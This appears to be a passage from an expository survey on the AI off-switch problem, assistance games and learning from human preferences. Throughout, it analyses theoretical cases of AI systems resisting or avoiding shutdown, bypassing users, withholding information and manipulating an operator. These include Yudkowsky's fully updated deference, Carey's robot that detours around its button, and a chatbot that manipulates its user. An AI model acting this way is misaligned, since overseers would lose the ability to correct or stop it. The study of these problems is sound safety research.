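### When the human sees less than the system

The human in the off-switch game knows exactly what the action is worth. Someone supervising an AI agent that has read thousands of files usually doesn't. Garber and colleagues therefore let each player see only part of the situation. In their File Deletion Game, a user wants to delete some files, and an assistant has obtained code to do it. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows whether the code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

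| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| User has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| User has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user has to decide without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0 the average payoff is −1, so she refuses, and on version 2.0 it is +2, so she agrees. The overall average is 1. The assistant does better by running legacy code without asking, which averages 1, and asking only about modern code. The user then allows modern code only on version 2.0, so asking about modern code averages 2.5. This plan averages 1.75 overall and is the only optimal one. The assistant therefore bypasses the user half the time, even though she is perfectly rational, the two share every payoff, and the assistant is uncertain whether the code will help.

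Theorem 1 still holds in a narrower form. If the human knows everything the assistant knows, some optimal plan has the assistant always defer, even if neither of them knows the full situation. The assistant never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. It also helps if the assistant can tell the human everything it has seen, because she can then make the decision herself.

Partial improvements in what the user knows or what the assistant can tell her can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three system versions, a user who sees only the first digit of her version number gets an assistant that always asks, and the average payoff is 1. If she sees the full number, the assistant starts running one type of code without asking, and the average rises to 4/3. Her extra information makes possible a better division of labour that involves less asking. Garber and colleagues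 also construct games in which allowing the assistant one more possible message takes it from always deferring to almost never deferring.

In all of these optimal plans, avoiding the off switch benefits the human, as measured by the payoffs. This is a concern if the payoffs omit something she cares about. Garber and colleagues argue that they may, since a reward function can be too simple to express what a person wants. Their examples prove that such cases exist, but the paper leaves open how common they are.

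### Helpful systems that hide information

A system that shares the human's reward can also have reasons to limit what she sees. Emmons and colleagues say that an action interferes with observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and give the human more information. They identify three motives for such interference.

An assistant may hide information to communicate what it knows. In one example, a user lists the available versions of a software package and installs one. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with the rest of her system, but it can communicate only by removing entries from the list, so its best strategy is to remove the incompatible ones. If it could tell her which to choose, some optimal strategy would leave the list unchanged. The example also shows why hiding is hard to define. Someone who sees only that entries are missing has lost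 information, but someone who knows the assistant's rule can tell from the shortened list which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues proved that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't interfere, when judged from the view of someone who knows that policy.

An assistant may also hide information to learn what the user wants. Suppose she is choosing between two computers that are both built around ordinary processors, and the assistant needs to know whether she prefers graphics processors for later jobs. It could make one computer look like a graphics machine and watch which she picks. The assistant no longer has this reason to hide information if she can state her preference, or if she and the assistant have agreed on a code for expressing it through her choices.

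The remaining motive comes from human error, and it arises even when neither player has private information. Suppose a user must choose between two settings. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual identifies the right setting and its value, while a short summary identifies only the right setting, so with the summary she values it at 4. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she picks correctly 98% of the time with the summary, for an average of about 3.93. With the manual, she is almost always correct when the right setting is worth 7 but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1. Her average falls to about 3.86, so the assistant should withhold the manual.

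The advantage is tiny, and it exists only because the Boltzmann formula makes errors more likely when the options are close in value. A real user who can see that one setting is slightly better might still pick it every time. The assistant would then have withheld the manual because of an error she doesn't make.

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a user choosing among five products. Each product's value was the sum of two attributes, one that only the user could see and a second that the assistant could sometimes see. When the user chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products, in effect choosing for her, even when it could see the second attribute for only two of them. With a more reliable user, the assistant had to weigh the information it could convey by hiding products against the information that hiding them destroyed. When the assistant had no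 private information, every product it hid lowered the average reward.

### Deference in systems that learn from preferences

In the original off-switch game, the robot already has beliefs about the human's utility function. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds a step in which the robot forms these beliefs. The human sends a message containing her choices between pairs of options, much like a set of RLHF labels. The robot uses it to update a probability distribution over her utility function, then acts, defers or does nothing. The human makes random errors both in the message and when deciding whether to switch the robot off.

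The main results still hold. An uncertain robot always does best by deferring to a rational human. If the robot is certain and the human makes errors, deferring is never its best choice. When the robot is uncertain and the human makes errors, whether it should defer depends on how uncertain it is and how large the errors are. If sending messages carries a penalty, a robot that is certain never defers, even to a perfectly rational human, because her answer would not be useful enough to outweigh the penalty.

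This matters for ordinary reward models, which keep a single estimate of the reward. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only the most probable utility function never deferred. Robots that used any of three approximations to the posterior sometimes did, and the choice of approximation made little difference. The simulation illustrates the theorem more than it tests it, since a robot with only one estimate behaves as if it were certain. Benavoli and colleagues also count any failure to defer as disabling the off switch, and they assume that both players know the correct prior, which they say is unlikely in practice.

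Later that year, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) extended the analysis in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* to cover how the robot chooses what to propose. One rule, which they call "corporate", picks the proposal that the human is most likely to accept. If the human is rational and the robot knows her preferences, this rule allows the robot to propose anything even slightly better than what she already has, whereas a rule that maximizes value finds the best option. Approval can therefore become a target again within an assistance game if designers make the robot choose proposals by how likely she is to accept them.

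Benavoli and colleagues are more concerned with people who have no overall preference between two options. One answer may be kinder and another more accurate, and a rater may be unable to rank them. RLHF usually makes her pick one anyway. If she sees the same pair again, she may pick the other answer, and a robot that assumes a complete ranking will treat the reversal as an error. It will then estimate that she is less reliable and have less reason to defer to her, although she has made no mistake. They propose letting people say that they can't choose, and modelling their preferences with several utility functions instead of one.

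Elliott Thornley proved that, under standard decision theory, a robot discriminating enough to be useful will often care whether someone presses its shutdown button, and will then try to prevent or cause this. Benavoli and colleagues address the problem by giving a shutdown instruction lexical priority, which means that no amount of success at the task can outweigh disobeying it. A robot built this way would obey even if it were certain about everything else the person wanted. However, the priority is hard to learn from preference data, so in practice designers would have to write it in.

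### Correction in a single step

These results all describe optimal robots, but optimal behaviour in an assistance game is usually impractical to find. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of games in which it is easy to find. They call a robot corrigible if the human can redirect it to any goal, whatever the robot believed at first, which is a different property from accepting shutdown.

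In their example, a human and a robot are building one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player will add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, and shape L needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the human wants A and places a block at the side. A robot that uses standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes she is working as if alone. Someone who wanted A would certainly start at the side, while someone who wanted L might start with either block. If the robot's initial probability for A was b, the new probability is

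2b / (1 + b).

When b is 0.2, this is one third, so the robot puts its block on top and builds L. If the human had started on top, the robot would have added a side block and also built L. When b is below one third, nothing she can do in that step gets her shape A, and assuming she is more rational doesn't help.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot assumes instead that the human chooses her move with the robot's reaction in mind. Someone who wants L does slightly better by starting on top, because a robot that sometimes errs is less likely to misread that move. Starting at the side therefore signals A. As the assumed human approaches perfect rationality, the probability the robot assigns to A approaches one, whatever nonzero probability it began with. The method takes about as much computation as planning with a known goal. Each goal must have its own signalling move, and signalling must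 not reduce the human's reward.

The robot also has to interpret the signal correctly. A person who wants L and isn't thinking about the robot may well start at the side, since either block is fine for her. The new robot would then add a second side block and build A, whereas the standard robot would have finished L if its initial probability for A was below one third. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that earlier work raised this kind of sensitivity to the human model. They reply that a robot that responds strongly to people's actions gives them more control over the outcome, even when the model is inaccurate. Their test compared the two methods in the block-building game with simulated players, so it doesn't show whether people would discover the convention and use that control.

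## When the incentive to defer disappears

In the off-switch game, the robot can find out whether its plan is good only by proposing it and waiting for the person's decision. A robot that can also learn by watching people, or by reading what they write, has less need to wait. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that a capable enough robot of this kind would resist shutdown even while still unsure what people want. The argument appears in *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry from about 2017 on Arbital, a website for technical explanations.

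### Why learning can beat shutdown

The entry describes an AI system that considers three utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, each a different way of scoring outcomes. It initially assigns each a probability of one third. No single outcome scores close to the best possible under all three. The system also assumes that people know which function is right and that, if it shut down, they would achieve fairly good outcomes under that function on their own.

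Suppose the system can bring about an outcome worth 10 under one function and 0 under the others, or a compromise worth 5 under each of two functions. Without the system, people would reach an outcome worth 7 under the right function. The system comes to favour U₁ and starts work on it, then sees its programmers approaching the shutdown button. Because the programmers know which function is right, the system concludes that U₁ is wrong and assigns a probability of 50% to each of U₂ and U₃. Continuing with U₁ is now worth 0. Switching to U₂ or U₃, or compromising between them, is worth 5 on average. Shutting down is worth 7, so the system shuts down.

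In general, it prefers shutdown to the best compromise c when

½U₂(c) + ½U₃(c) < ½U₂(h₂) + ½U₃(h₃),

where h₂ and h₃ are the outcomes people would reach if U₂ or U₃ were right. People can be much less capable than the system and still satisfy this condition, because they know what to aim for. Their knowledge is worth most when the system has many very different hypotheses left, since no compromise then does well. It is worth little when compromise is easy. If the only question is whether people want paperclips or staples, a powerful system will probably do better by making half of each than people could do by themselves.

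So far the example favours assistance games. Yudkowsky objects that the system could instead prevent the shutdown, gather evidence until it knows which function is right, and then maximize that one. If learning uses up one unit of value, this plan is worth 9, which is more than the 7 from shutting down. Even if the system settles on the right function only with probability q and achieves nothing otherwise, the plan is worth 10q − 1, which is more than 7 whenever q is above 0.8.

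The system can make this comparison before it has learned anything. It only has to predict that, whichever function it ends up with, it will do better by that function than people would. It therefore has a reason to prevent shutdown while it is still uncertain, and designers can't count on a safe early period in which it defers because it has a lot to learn.

The same reasoning applies if the designers find out that the prior was wrong and try to replace it. The system will evaluate the replacement using its current prior, and by that standard the change usually makes things worse.

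In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (2022), Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave found a milder form of this behaviour in a repeated off-switch game. In one example, the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two possible actions. It proposes one, and the person tells it to switch off. If there were only one round, the robot would obey, since it now knows the action is harmful. With 99 rounds left, it does better to skip a turn and propose the other action. Letting the person answer "wait" as well as "switch off" can restore obedience. A person who wanted to hear another proposal would say "wait", so the robot can infer from an order to switch off that nothing it could propose is worth having.

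The robots that disobeyed in these games mostly paused or asked again, and were unlikely to carry out the action the person had just rejected. That is much less alarming than Yudkowsky's case. But the repair also depends on the robot having a hypothesis on which all its options are bad, because without one, an order to switch off can't convince it that they are.

### Why permanent uncertainty does not help

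Arbital explains why, even if learning makes the system resist, designers can't solve the problem by building one that expects never to learn which function is right. Shutdown was attractive because people would act differently depending on whether U₂ or U₃ was right, which means the system can find out which is right by watching them. If people would do the same thing either way, watching them reveals nothing, but then a single course of action does acceptably under both functions. A more capable system can probably find a better one and has no need to hand over control to people.

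Designers could instead make the system uncertain about something that has no connection with human behaviour. It would then have no reason to defer to people, since they would know no more about the matter than it does. Once it had gathered all the evidence it could, it would maximize the probability-weighted average of the three functions, as a robot does when its learning phase is over. Its remaining uncertainty would no longer affect what it did.

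Designers want a system that treats a shutdown attempt as a sign that its whole way of learning has gone wrong. This is hard to build with Bayesian methods, because a Bayesian system treats the attempt as evidence, updates on it, and then relies on the updated beliefs. To do what designers want, it would have to expect its conclusions to be wrong even after allowing for that expectation. The nearest parallel Arbital offers is Death in Damascus, a decision theory puzzle in which a near-perfect predictor tells a traveller that he will die in whichever of two cities he chooses. Decision theorists disagree about how the traveller should reason, and nobody has turned the parallel into a working design.

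### A sign error

Yudkowsky's system might at least be learning the right thing. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two reasons why an AI system might not defer: it might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs a game in which a programmer's mistake makes the second problem fatal. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.)

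A human knows the value of θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. She recommends one of two paths to a robot, which then chooses for itself. The safe path is worth 1. The risky path is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The robot has the correct formula in 90% of cases. In the other 10%, a programmer's sign error makes it calculate 2 + 52θ instead. The robot has the right prior over θ but assigns zero probability to its formula being wrong.

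With the sign error, the robot values the risky path at either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky path whatever the human recommends. By its formula, a sensible human would recommend the risky path for either value of θ. If she recommends the safe one, the robot puts this down to a random mistake and learns nothing about θ. The best results she can hope for are these:

| Robot's formula | θ | Share of cases | Best result for the human |
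|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 45% | 2 |
| Correct | 1 | 45% | 1 |
| Sign error | 0 | 5% | 2 |
| Sign error | 1 | 5% | −50 |

The last row contributes −2.5 to the average, and the total is −1.05. No policy gives the human a positive expected value. If every robot had the correct formula, the game would be worth 1.5 to her.

Carey then puts a shutdown button on the risky path, with shutdown worth 0. The faulty robot still carries on, because it expects 2 or 54 from doing so. If programmers instead hard-code the robot to shut down whenever the human says so, whatever it calculates, the human can recommend the safe path and order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one. Working robots then earn 1 and faulty ones 0, for an average of 0.9.

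Hard-coding works only if the robot has to pass the button. In another version of the game, the robot can go around the button, and the faulty robot does. Its formula implies that no sensible human would order a shutdown, but the robot also assumes that humans occasionally give random orders, so it stays away from the button to avoid that risk. The loss of 50 in 5% of cases returns, and the game's value is negative again.

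Offering the robot a large reward for shutting down also fails, because robots that work properly then shut themselves down too and the human gets nothing. A subtler patch, called utility indifference, gives the robot exactly the reward for shutting down that it would have expected from carrying on. In Carey's version, this works if the detour around the button leaves the robot slightly worse off, but fails if the detour leaves it slightly better off, for example because the robot can use the button's parts for something else.

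The faulty robot fails because it has only one formula. Suppose its designers had included both, with probabilities of 90% and 10%. A sensible human would recommend the safe path only if the correct formula held and θ was 1, so that advice would make the robot almost certain of both. It would then value the risky path at close to −50 and take the safe one. This protects against a sign error the designers anticipated. Carey replies that a generally safe system would need to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. He would prefer a shutdown module that is small enough for programmers to verify, that works even when the rest of the system contains serious errors, and that the system has no incentive to remove.

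The weight this example deserves depends on how likely such errors are. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that they are likely enough to support fears of catastrophe. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that most systems would recognize a request to shut down as credible evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, especially if people say how worried they are. Anyone who expects a system to ignore an emphatic warning has to defend the assumption that it is badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them. Carey's faulty robot is confused in this way, but Carey assumes the 10% to make the example work and does not estimate how often designers make such mistakes.

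### Obedience and missing features

A more ordinary mistake is to leave out something that people care about. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that receives a series of orders, learns about the human's preferences from them, and decides whether to obey each one. They measure the robot's obedience (the probability that it follows an order) and its "autonomy advantage" (how much more reward it earns than a robot that always obeys).

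If the robot's models are right, the advantage of letting it act independently is never negative. The best robot acts on the average of its posterior over the human's preferences, and it obeys every order only if the human always gives the best one. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best. Humans who made more mistakes eventually gained more from the robot's independence, though the robot took longer to learn from them. Here the incentive to defer fades as Yudkowsky predicts, and the human benefits as a result.

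The result changes when the robot's list of features is wrong. If the list lacks a feature that the human cares about, some of her orders seem pointless to the robot, so it obeys less than it should and can do worse than a robot that always obeys. Irrelevant extra features do much less harm. They make the robot more obedient than it would be with the right list, and it still eventually reaches the greatest possible advantage. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features.

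Milli and colleagues also propose a way for the robot to notice that it is missing features. They start with a robot that acts on whichever preferences best fit the orders it has received. (A wrong estimate of how noisy the human is doesn't affect this robot's choices, although it can affect those of the fully Bayesian one.) If it has seen only one order, it will obey as long as some possible preferences would make that order the best choice. Milli and colleagues have the robot obey its first ten orders without question and work out, for each one, whether it would have obeyed if it had seen that order alone. If it often would not have, its features probably can't account for what the human wants, and it keeps obeying from then on. In simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing and just as well when none were.

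Carey points out that the test can't catch every error, because it uses the robot's own description of what the human did. Suppose the robot's software records a good action and a bad one as the same action. The human keeps choosing the good one. The robot predicts her choices perfectly, passes the test, and then carries out the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will ignore every shutdown order from then on, having found no sign that its model is wrong.

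### Conditions for a guarantee

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, set out what a CIRL system needs in order to be "shutdown aligned". A system is shutdown aligned if it always shuts down when, given what the human knows, carrying on would be worse for her than stopping. They prove that a CIRL system has this property if four conditions hold:

- By the time it decides whether to shut down, it knows the human's values from its observations.
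- Its decision determines whether shutdown actually happens.
- The human never requests shutdown when carrying on would be better.
- It knows everything the human has observed, apart from her values, which it has to learn.

These conditions are sufficient, so a system that fails one of them may still behave well. But a system that meets them all has learned the human's values correctly and has all her information, so it hardly needs her to tell it anything. Garber and colleagues showed that an assistant with all the human's information never needs to defer to her. The guarantee therefore helps little when designers want a shutdown button in case the learning has gone wrong.

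Carey and Everitt also prove that a shutdown-aligned system must let the human give an accurate instruction and must follow it if four conditions hold: the system doesn't shut down in every case, its decision determines whether it shuts down, shutting down is safe, and it remains uncertain whether the human would be better off if it stopped. The last condition is hard to combine with the requirement that the system already know the human's values.

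Even a shutdown-aligned system can leave the human without control. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what she asks, yet still shuts down exactly when doing so is best for her. If she came to care mainly about the chatbot obeying her, she would be worse off than if it had shut down.

A CIRL system may choose a strategy like this. In another of Carey and Everitt's examples, an operator wants one of three things. If the system leaves her alone and does what she asks, the result is worth 2/3. The system can do slightly better by manipulating her in a way that distorts her request, provided it can work out what she originally wanted. If it is wrong about how the distortion works, the result is worth −2/3, which is worse than shutting down. They suggest making obedience a constraint on the system instead of hoping it will follow from learning.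 Their method also requires the human to notice whenever shutdown is needed, and the definition of "needed" refers to her true utility function, which the designers don't have.

### Does it matter if the system stops deferring?

The AI researcher Ivan Vendrov argues that losing the incentive to defer does no harm if the system's prior includes the true utility function. In Yudkowsky's example, people's actual utility function isn't among the three the system considers. Suppose instead that it is U₂, one of the three. With the numbers above, the system refuses to shut down, learns that U₂ is right, and produces an outcome worth 9, compared with the 7 that people would have achieved alone. People who understood the situation would have wanted it to stay on. A system could be wrong about this because it overrates its abilities, but a more capable system should make that mistake less often. Vendrov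 concedes that developers may select systems for effective action more than for accurate beliefs, and that keeping a system's uncertainty well calibrated may reduce its performance. He regards these as separate problems from deference.

Stuart Russell made a similar reply in an exchange with Yudkowsky published on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The blog's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), named after Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI, illustrates the problem with a system whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It asks people what the colour is, and once it has the answer it has no further use for them. Russell objects that such a system is certain of something absurd, that people want only paperclips. It could be certain of this only if its designers had given zero probability to every alternative.

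Russell also questions whether "keep observing" is a separate option, since in the off-switch game it would be another action the robot could propose. If observing might do harm, for instance because the robot is blocking a railway line or using scarce resources, an uncertain robot should ask first. If observing is certain to be harmless, nobody has reason to object. This works as long as the robot considers some hypothesis under which staying on is bad for people. In Yudkowsky's example, staying on and learning is the best plan under every function the robot considers, so it has no reason to ask.

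Yudkowsky answers that a system stops asking once it no longer expects further evidence to be worth collecting, even if it is still uncertain. It can also predict when it will reach that point and protect itself in advance. He expects that any learning rule anyone can currently write down would by then have settled on something far from human values. If someone did find the right rule, nobody would need to correct the resulting system. But the system still wouldn't accept correction, so a mistake in a single line of the rule could be permanent.

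They also disagree about how bad a small error would be. Russell imagines a system whose prior excludes the true utility function but includes one that is 0.1% different, meaning that maximizing it gives people at least 99.9% of what they could have had. That would probably be far better than anything they could achieve alone. But Russell is measuring the error by its result, which designers can't see in advance. A utility function that leaves out one thing people care about may agree with the true one in almost every familiar situation and still have terrible results when maximized, as in the example of the engineer who forgot to mention lava.

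Paul Christiano, whose 2017 paper introduced RLHF, accepts much of Vendrov's reasoning but draws a different lesson from it. Researchers became interested in systems that accept correction because they doubted that anyone could write a procedure that would learn the right values even from unlimited data, and they wanted a way to be safe without solving that problem. Assuming that the prior contains the truth and that the evidence will pick it out means assuming the problem is already solved. Christiano therefore thinks the problem of fully updated deference shows that uncertainty about utility doesn't remove the difficulty. He still thinks realistic uncertainty about human wishes is very unlikely to lead a system to kill everyone, because people obviously don't want that.

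Christiano also reports a conversation in which Russell seemed to accept that the problem may be hard in the limit. As Christiano understood him, Russell hoped that cognitive science could keep pace with AI, so that designers would always have a model of human values good enough for the systems of the day. Christiano finds this mostly plausible for a short period, or if AI itself does much of the cognitive science. The plan also requires that designers can replace the old model when a better one arrives. They can build the new model into new systems, but a system already in use may resist the change for the reasons Yudkowsky gives.

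The dispute is therefore about whether the model the system updates is right. In a comment on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Gleave imagines an assistant that has become certain that its user loves vanilla ice cream. When she asks for chocolate, the assistant attributes this to a bias against admitting to such a plain taste. This does little harm if she does prefer vanilla, but if she wants chocolate, asking again won't help, because the assistant already has an explanation for everything she says.

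## The human model as a specification written by designers

The bias that lets Gleave's imagined assistant dismiss a request for chocolate came from its designers, who either wrote it in or chose the method that produced it. P(label | θ) is an input to Bayes's rule, so the system can't get it from the labels alone. Designers therefore have to specify how people go wrong when they express what they want. On this objection, treating feedback as evidence moves the problem of specifying a goal from the reward function to the theory of human error.

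In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano sets aside other difficulties by imagining a system with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to infer from this table any reasonable approximation of what the person wants, and Christiano considers even that wide open. The table lets the system predict her perfectly, but a system that only predicts her can do no better than imitate her, mistakes included. To do better, it has to know which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, and it can't learn that by predicting her more accurately. Christiano therefore calls the error model, which describes those mistakes, "the main affair".

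Simple error models work in narrow domains. Christiano's example is driving from one place to another, where people behave roughly rationally and random noise explains most of their departures from rationality. He doubts that the same approach would work for designing a city or running a company. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) similarly expect every realistic human model to be wrong somewhere, except perhaps in very narrow domains, because a full account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology.

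Besides errors of judgement, the human model has to cover what a person is able to do, what she knows, and what she is planning. Steinhardt and Evans point out in an essay on inverse reinforcement learning that designers can be wrong about any of these. For example, someone who walks to a café that has already closed probably wanted a drink, but a system that assumes she knew the opening hours will infer that she wanted a walk.

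Their most detailed example is a calculation about a procrastinator called Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last one. The standard model treats her as rational apart from random noise. A rational person would do the task at once or never, so after six days of waiting the model assigns a very high probability to Alice not caring about it. When she does the work, the model treats the whole record as noise, and its estimate returns to roughly where it started. A second model allows for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give too much weight to the immediate present, and never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

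Choosing whichever model predicts best may not fix this. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes she enjoys boring work predicts her correctly on 99 days out of 100. A model that represents her goal correctly could be right every day, but a few small errors about how she pursues it would put its accuracy below 99%. The first model would then be chosen, even though the second describes her values better.

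### Ten labels from a biased rater

In the earlier example, a user compared a flattering answer with an accurate one ten times and chose flattery seven times. The Boltzmann model turned those labels into a 98% probability for hypothesis F, that the user wants flattery, over hypothesis A, that the user wants accuracy. Now suppose the user also feels a pull towards flattering answers that has nothing to do with what she wants. The log-odds that she picks the flattering answer become

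β × (reward of flattery − reward of accuracy) + b,

where b is the bias. Let β be 1 and b be 2. If F is true, the log-odds are 1 + 2 = 3, and she picks flattery about 95% of the time. If A is true, they are −1 + 2 = 1, and she still picks it 73% of the time.

A label for flattery is now weak evidence, because she would probably have given it anyway. It multiplies the odds of F by 0.953/0.731, or about 1.3. A label for accuracy goes against the bias and counts for much more, dividing the odds of F by about 5.7. Starting from even odds, the ten labels give

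1.303⁷ / 5.67³ ≈ 0.035,

which is about 29 to 1 against F. The same labels that left F at 98% now leave it at 3%.

More labels make the disagreement worse. If 70 of 100 labels favour flattery, the Boltzmann model gives odds of more than 10¹⁷ to 1 for F, and the model with a bias of 2 gives odds of more than 10¹⁴ to 1 against it. The two systems reach opposite conclusions with near certainty, although they differ only in a number the designers chose.

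| Bias towards flattery assumed by the designers (b) | Probability of F after the ten labels |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 85% |
| 1 | 42% |
| 2 | 3% |

The conclusion reverses at a bias of about 0.9. In Wen and colleagues' study, the log-odds that raters accepted a wrong answer rose by about 1 after RLHF in both set-ups. This suggests that the numbers in the table are not extreme, although it doesn't measure b, because the raters judged one answer at a time.

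### When a nearly correct model is good enough

When the true bias is 2, the Boltzmann model predicts that a user who wants accuracy will pick flattery 27% of the time, but she picks it 73% of the time. Designers can hope to build a more accurate model than that, so it matters in practice whether a small error in the human model leads to a small error in the inferred reward.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a nearly accurate human model can still lead to very inaccurate inferred preferences. Their negative theorem covers tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as steering. For any human model and any set of observed actions, there is a possible human who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation and whose most likely actions are the observed ones, but whose preferences are far from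 the inferred ones. The squared error is more than half the maximum that the space of preferences allows.

The proof changes the human's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1 once, and the system observes the pick. The imagined human follows the model, except that if she has one extreme preference, she is vastly more likely to pick a number in a tiny interval around the observed one. The interval is so narrow that her overall behaviour can stay close to the model. But her pick is strong evidence of the extreme preference, and the system's inference doesn't account for this.

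People are unlikely to have biases aimed at the very actions a system happens to record, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. They also prove a positive result:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average gap between the human and the model.

The gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the reward for something makes an action less likely, raising it further must not make that action more likely again. If the assumption holds, each improvement in the human model lowers the upper bound on the error. The paper includes a simple navigation problem that violates the assumption.

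Hong and colleagues then tested more natural biases. In small grid worlds, simulated people overestimated their control over events or gave too much weight to immediate rewards. Small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred reward. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them and mixed it, in varying proportions, with a near-perfect player to produce a series of human models. The closer the model was to the real players, the more accurately the system estimated where they were trying to land.

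This is good evidence that improving a human model helps, but weaker evidence that designers can make the improvement. The system had to infer only one number, the position of the pad, and the best human model was a copy of the players' own recorded behaviour. Designers who want to learn what people value in a career or a city have no comparable recording of people pursuing a known goal.

The positive theorem is also consistent with the flattery example. The gap between the Boltzmann model and a user with a bias of 2 is large, so the theorem allows a large error.

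### Which errors the standard models tolerate

The direction of an error in the human model can matter more than its size. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors are harmless when a system has unlimited data. They find that a system using the Boltzmann model still learns which behaviour is best if, in every situation, the person is more likely to take the best action than any other, whatever the exact probabilities.

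In the flattery example, this condition puts the dividing line at a bias of 1, where the pull towards flattery exactly cancels the value the user puts on accuracy. With a bias of 0.5, she still picks the accurate answer 62% of the time, so a Boltzmann system will eventually rank the answers correctly. With a bias of 2, she picks it only 27% of the time, and no number of labels will correct the system.

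Even a system that knows the best behaviour may have to choose between imperfect options. It will rank every possible behaviour correctly only if the Boltzmann model is right about everything except possibly β. Suppose three answers are worth 2, 0.9 and 0 to the user, and she overrates the middle one by 1 when she compares them. She still picks the best answer most often. But if the system must choose between the middle answer and an even chance of the other two, it will estimate the middle answer at 1.9 and the gamble at 1. It will give the middle answer, although that is worth only 0.9 to her and the gamble is worth 1.

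Other standard models do no better, and one that assumes people always act optimally tolerates no errors at all. None of the standard models tolerates a wrong account of how actions change the world or a wrong discount factor, the number γ that sets how much less later rewards count. Skalse and Abate were surprised by the discount factor result, since researchers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily.

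The reason for that result is a known ambiguity in rewards. Let Φ be any function that gives each state a number, and add

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward for each step. Over a whole path, the additions cancel except for a constant that depends only on the starting state. The person's behaviour stays the same, so a system can't tell whether the addition is there. If the true discount factor is slightly different, the additions no longer cancel. With 0.99 in place of 0.98, a state where Φ is 1,000 gains an extra 10 points per visit before discounting. Φ can be as large as you like, so a tiny error in γ can hide an enormous error in the reward.

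This test is strict because it counts a learned reward as wrong if the behaviour it favours differs at all from what the true reward favours. Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct discount factor to give a similar ranking of behaviours. Their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), replaces the yes-or-no test with a distance between two rewards that is zero when they rank all behaviours the same way. They still conclude that very mild errors in the human model can lead to very large errors in the learned reward.

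In the follow-up, Skalse and Abate also criticize the theorem of Hong and colleagues. It assumes that only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true, and it measures error by the ordinary distance between reward parameters. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 are very close by that measure, although one encourages an action and the other discourages it. Skalse and Abate also object that nobody has shown that strong log-concavity holds in typical cases.

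Hong and colleagues describe what happens on average when the reward has a simple, known form and the human's errors are smooth, while Skalse and Abate describe what can happen across all possible rewards, including strange ones with an enormous Φ. Skalse and Abate accept in their 2022 paper that some of the negative results disappear if designers know that the true reward belongs to a restricted class. Designers who rely on the more favorable results are therefore making an assumption about what people want as well as about how they err.

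### How real raters depart from the standard model

Researchers have found that raters depart from Bradley–Terry, the standard rater model in RLHF, in several ways that have very different consequences.

One departure from the standard model seems to do little harm. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) consider a system that loses a point for every step it takes to reach a goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Each clip has a total reward of −2, so the standard model predicts an even split between them. Most people would surely prefer the first. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, which is how much worse it leaves things than the best possible behaviour would have. The first clip has a regret of 0 and the second a regret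 of 4, since the system has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. With regret in place of total reward, and β at 1, the formula predicts that 98% of raters will choose the first clip. In 2022, Knox and colleagues had found that regret fitted a set of human choices better than total reward did.

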